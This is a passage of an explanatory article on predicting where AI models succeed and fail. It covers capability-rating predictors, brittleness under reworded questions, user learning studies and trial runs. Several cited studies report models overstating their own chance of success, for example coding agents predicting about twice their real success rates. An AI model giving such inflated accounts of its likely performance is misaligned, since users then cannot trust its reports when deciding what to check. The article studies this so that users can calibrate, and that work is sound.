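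To predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on each model's results. The program received a question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess, and estimated the chance that the model would get the question right. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is for new questions from tasks it had seen in training, and it fell to 81% on unfamiliar tasks and 75% on unfamiliar benchmarks.

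A benchmark average assigns the same chance of success to every question, so it can't distinguish between them. A stronger alternative was a language model that Zhou and colleagues trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did as well as the simple program on familiar tasks, but its accuracy fell to 79% on unfamiliar tasks and dropped sharply on unfamiliar benchmarks. It also took 300 hours to train for each model, compared with four seconds for the simple program.

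Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports "~88% accuracy" in predicting how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks. This figure seems to come from a measure that compares right and wrong answers, applied to predictions about GPT-4o on familiar tasks. It isn't the share of predictions that were correct. On unfamiliar tasks, the score for GPT-4o was 85%.

The predictions were least reliable for reasoning models, where people now need them most. On unfamiliar benchmarks, prediction scores fell by 5 to 11 percentage points for reasoning models and by 1 to 6 for other models. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the set had too few questions that were hard enough for the best models to get wrong. All the questions were in text, so the ratings can't predict mistakes with pictures, which remain common in late 2026. *Nature* published the research in 2026, and the ADeLe Team has called for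 new versions that keep up with newer models and agents.

### Reliable and brittle abilities

Two models that both get 80% of answers right can still differ in another way that matters to users. One may be erratic, with an 80% chance of getting any question right however the user words it, while the other is steady, always getting the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong.

| | Erratic model | Steady model |
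|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 80% | 80% |
| Right at least once with five wordings | 99.97% | 80% |
| Right with all five wordings | 33% | 80% |

The erratic model is better for a programmer who can test each answer and try again, but a company that sends unchecked answers to customers is better off with the steady model, because its staff can learn which questions to keep away from it.

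Faghih, Cheng and colleagues measured this difference for more than twenty models on six benchmarks in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (2026). They had a language model reword each question and kept only the versions that other models judged to have the same meaning, which typically left seven to ten wordings per question. They call a model's ability to answer a question reliable if the model succeeds with every wording, brittle if it succeeds with only some, and absent if it succeeds with none.

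The typical model was brittle on 37% of questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, 55% in a test of common misconceptions, and 20% to 24% in two mathematics benchmarks and one on using software tools. Wording affected the answers more than chance did. When Qwen-3 8B answered a question from the misconceptions test twice, it gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of cases if the wording stayed the same and in 17.2% if the wording changed.

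Faghih and colleagues also compared 118 pairs of models with nearly the same average. In 53% of the pairs, one model was more likely to succeed with at least one of five wordings and the other was more likely to succeed with all five. Much of this is arithmetic, because if two models have the same average and one has more questions that it always gets right, it will usually also have more that it always gets wrong. Both gaps exceeded two percentage points in only 11 of the pairs, but they could be large. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average on MMLU, yet the older model was 10 points more likely to succeed with all five wordings and 9.3 points less likely to succeed with at least one.

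An upgrade can also make a model less reliable without changing its average accuracy much. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 models lowered their accuracy on MMLU by only 3 points, but it lowered the share of questions they answered reliably by 10.9 points. Most of the models in the study were small or old, so the best models of late 2026 are probably more reliable on these questions.

Users can try the same test by asking an important question in several ways. If the answers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But the model may also give the same wrong answer every time, and a user who doesn't know the right answer can't distinguish that from a reliable ability.

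### Asking the model

Predicting a model's success would be simpler if the model could do it itself. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another estimated the chance that it would work, either before the first copy started or after reading the finished code. The last two columns show how often a success received a higher estimate than a failure. Guessing would score 50%.

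| | Predicted success, after | Actual success | Success rated higher, before | Success rated higher, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 64% | 55% |

All three models predicted success rates at least twice as high as their actual rates. Reading the finished code didn't help them tell successes from failures, and may have made them worse at it. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracted the models from what made the task hard.

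Users can correct a model's overconfidence by keeping a record of its estimates and results. If GPT-5.2 Codex predicts a 73% chance of success on average but succeeds 35% of the time, its user can lower every estimate accordingly. This doesn't help the user decide which code to check when the estimates are almost as high for failures as for successes. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code equally, so it was no better than subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate.

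Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found the same optimism in *Blind Spots*, when they asked models to forecast their success at tasks that involve typing commands to a computer. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

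*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that most models were better than chance at telling which tasks they would succeed at and which they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for Claude models. After seeing that they had failed at earlier tasks, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions about which tasks to take on, while others didn't change.

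Asking a model to rate something other than its confidence may predict its mistakes better. In *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated their confidence, the effort the question had required, their ability and several other things. Effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did. Effort worked best on questions that needed reasoning, while ability and confidence worked best on those that needed recall. The best rating for each model was about 7 to 10 percentage points better than confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results.

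Even when a model forecasts its own accuracy well, the forecast may not reflect any knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions and asked how often they would be right in each subject. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.43 with the models' accuracy. The correlation was 0.40 when the researchers asked about capable AI agents in general, so the models seemed to be describing AI rather than themselves. Other models' measured results had a much higher correlation with a model's accuracy, at 0.83. A user can therefore better predict how a model will do in a subject by looking at similar models' results than by asking the model.

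### Practice and hints

Better measurements are useful only if they change what people expect. Practice can help, as it did for people with at least intermediate French in Han and colleagues' speech translation study. But every participant also received a score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of this feedback from the effect of practice alone.

The study also tested two kinds of help, with 15 people in each group. One group saw the system's transcript of the French recording. Another saw highlights on parts of the translation that probably contained errors. The highlights raised accuracy, but participants came to depend on them and learned less about where the system tended to fail. Participants learned more from the transcripts, perhaps because these showed the cause of a mistake. For example, a person who sees that the system transcribed a name incorrectly can expect errors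 with other names.

These results are tentative, since each group had only four or five people with basic French and four or five fluent speakers. The highlights were also better than those a real product could offer, because the program that made them had access to a correct English version, which people who need machine translation don't have.

People may learn to predict a system from examples only when its behavior matches an idea they already have. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining the algorithm. Participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They did well when the algorithm followed a single, familiar concept and applied it much as they would. When any of these conditions failed, their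 predictions were close to guesses, even if the algorithm simply counted certain words. Algorithms based on language models could be predictable if they met the conditions.

The finding concerns how people rank posts, not the mistakes a model makes, but it suggests which weaknesses people could learn. "It is bad at sport" is a single familiar idea, although participants in the translation study still had trouble noticing it after 16 passages. "It fails when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text" is much harder to apply, because most people can't tell which answers are unlikely. A developer might do better to describe the second weakness through familiar cases, such as unusual names and exact counts.

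### Telling people about weaknesses

Morris and colleagues propose that developers publish jaggedness profiles and add short tutorials in which new users see the model succeed at some tasks and fail at others. A model could also warn users when a request falls in a weak area, or suggest a different model. They report no measurements of how these proposals affect users, and they concede that the information might confuse people. The warnings would also require models to identify their own weak areas, which they have mostly been unable to do so far.

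The closest evidence is about how AI is presented and how people learn to use it. People were less likely to give an AI every task when it was presented as less human-like. General training is less promising, since advice on writing prompts didn't help consultants with the case that GPT-4 got wrong. But that advice was about getting more out of the model, so a course on recognising its weak areas could have a different effect.

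Disclosure that is too broad could also do harm. If a warning that a model makes mistakes in arithmetic leads people to expect it to fail at all mathematics, the warning will have the same effect as seeing the model make one silly mistake. An experiment would have to measure whether people use the model less on its weak tasks and as much as before on its strong ones, because a general fall in trust would not be a success.

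### Trial runs

The most direct way to predict how well a model will do someone's work is to try it on a sample of that work. ADeLe's results support this indirectly, because predictions were better for familiar tasks than for unfamiliar ones. A trial also avoids relying on benchmark averages, which may not match the reliability users experience.

Past work makes a good sample because the right answers are already known, so a fluent mistake is less likely to go unnoticed. The sample should include easy tasks as well as hard ones, since people seldom think to test the easy ones. It should also be larger than most people would expect. If a model gets 20 out of 20 tasks right, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. That limit falls to about 5% after 60 successes in a row and to 1% after about 300.

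These 95% confidence limits apply only to the kind of task tested. Testing a model on 20 letters shows little about how well it will handle invoices. Users also have to repeat the trial when the model changes. At Epoch AI, models went from certain failure at basic charts to usual success within eight months.

Using a model for a long time is no substitute for measuring its results. The developers in METR's 2025 experiment might have noticed that AI was slowing them down if they had timed comparable tasks with and without it. Researchers do not seem to have compared the later decisions of people who ran such trials with those of people who didn't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.
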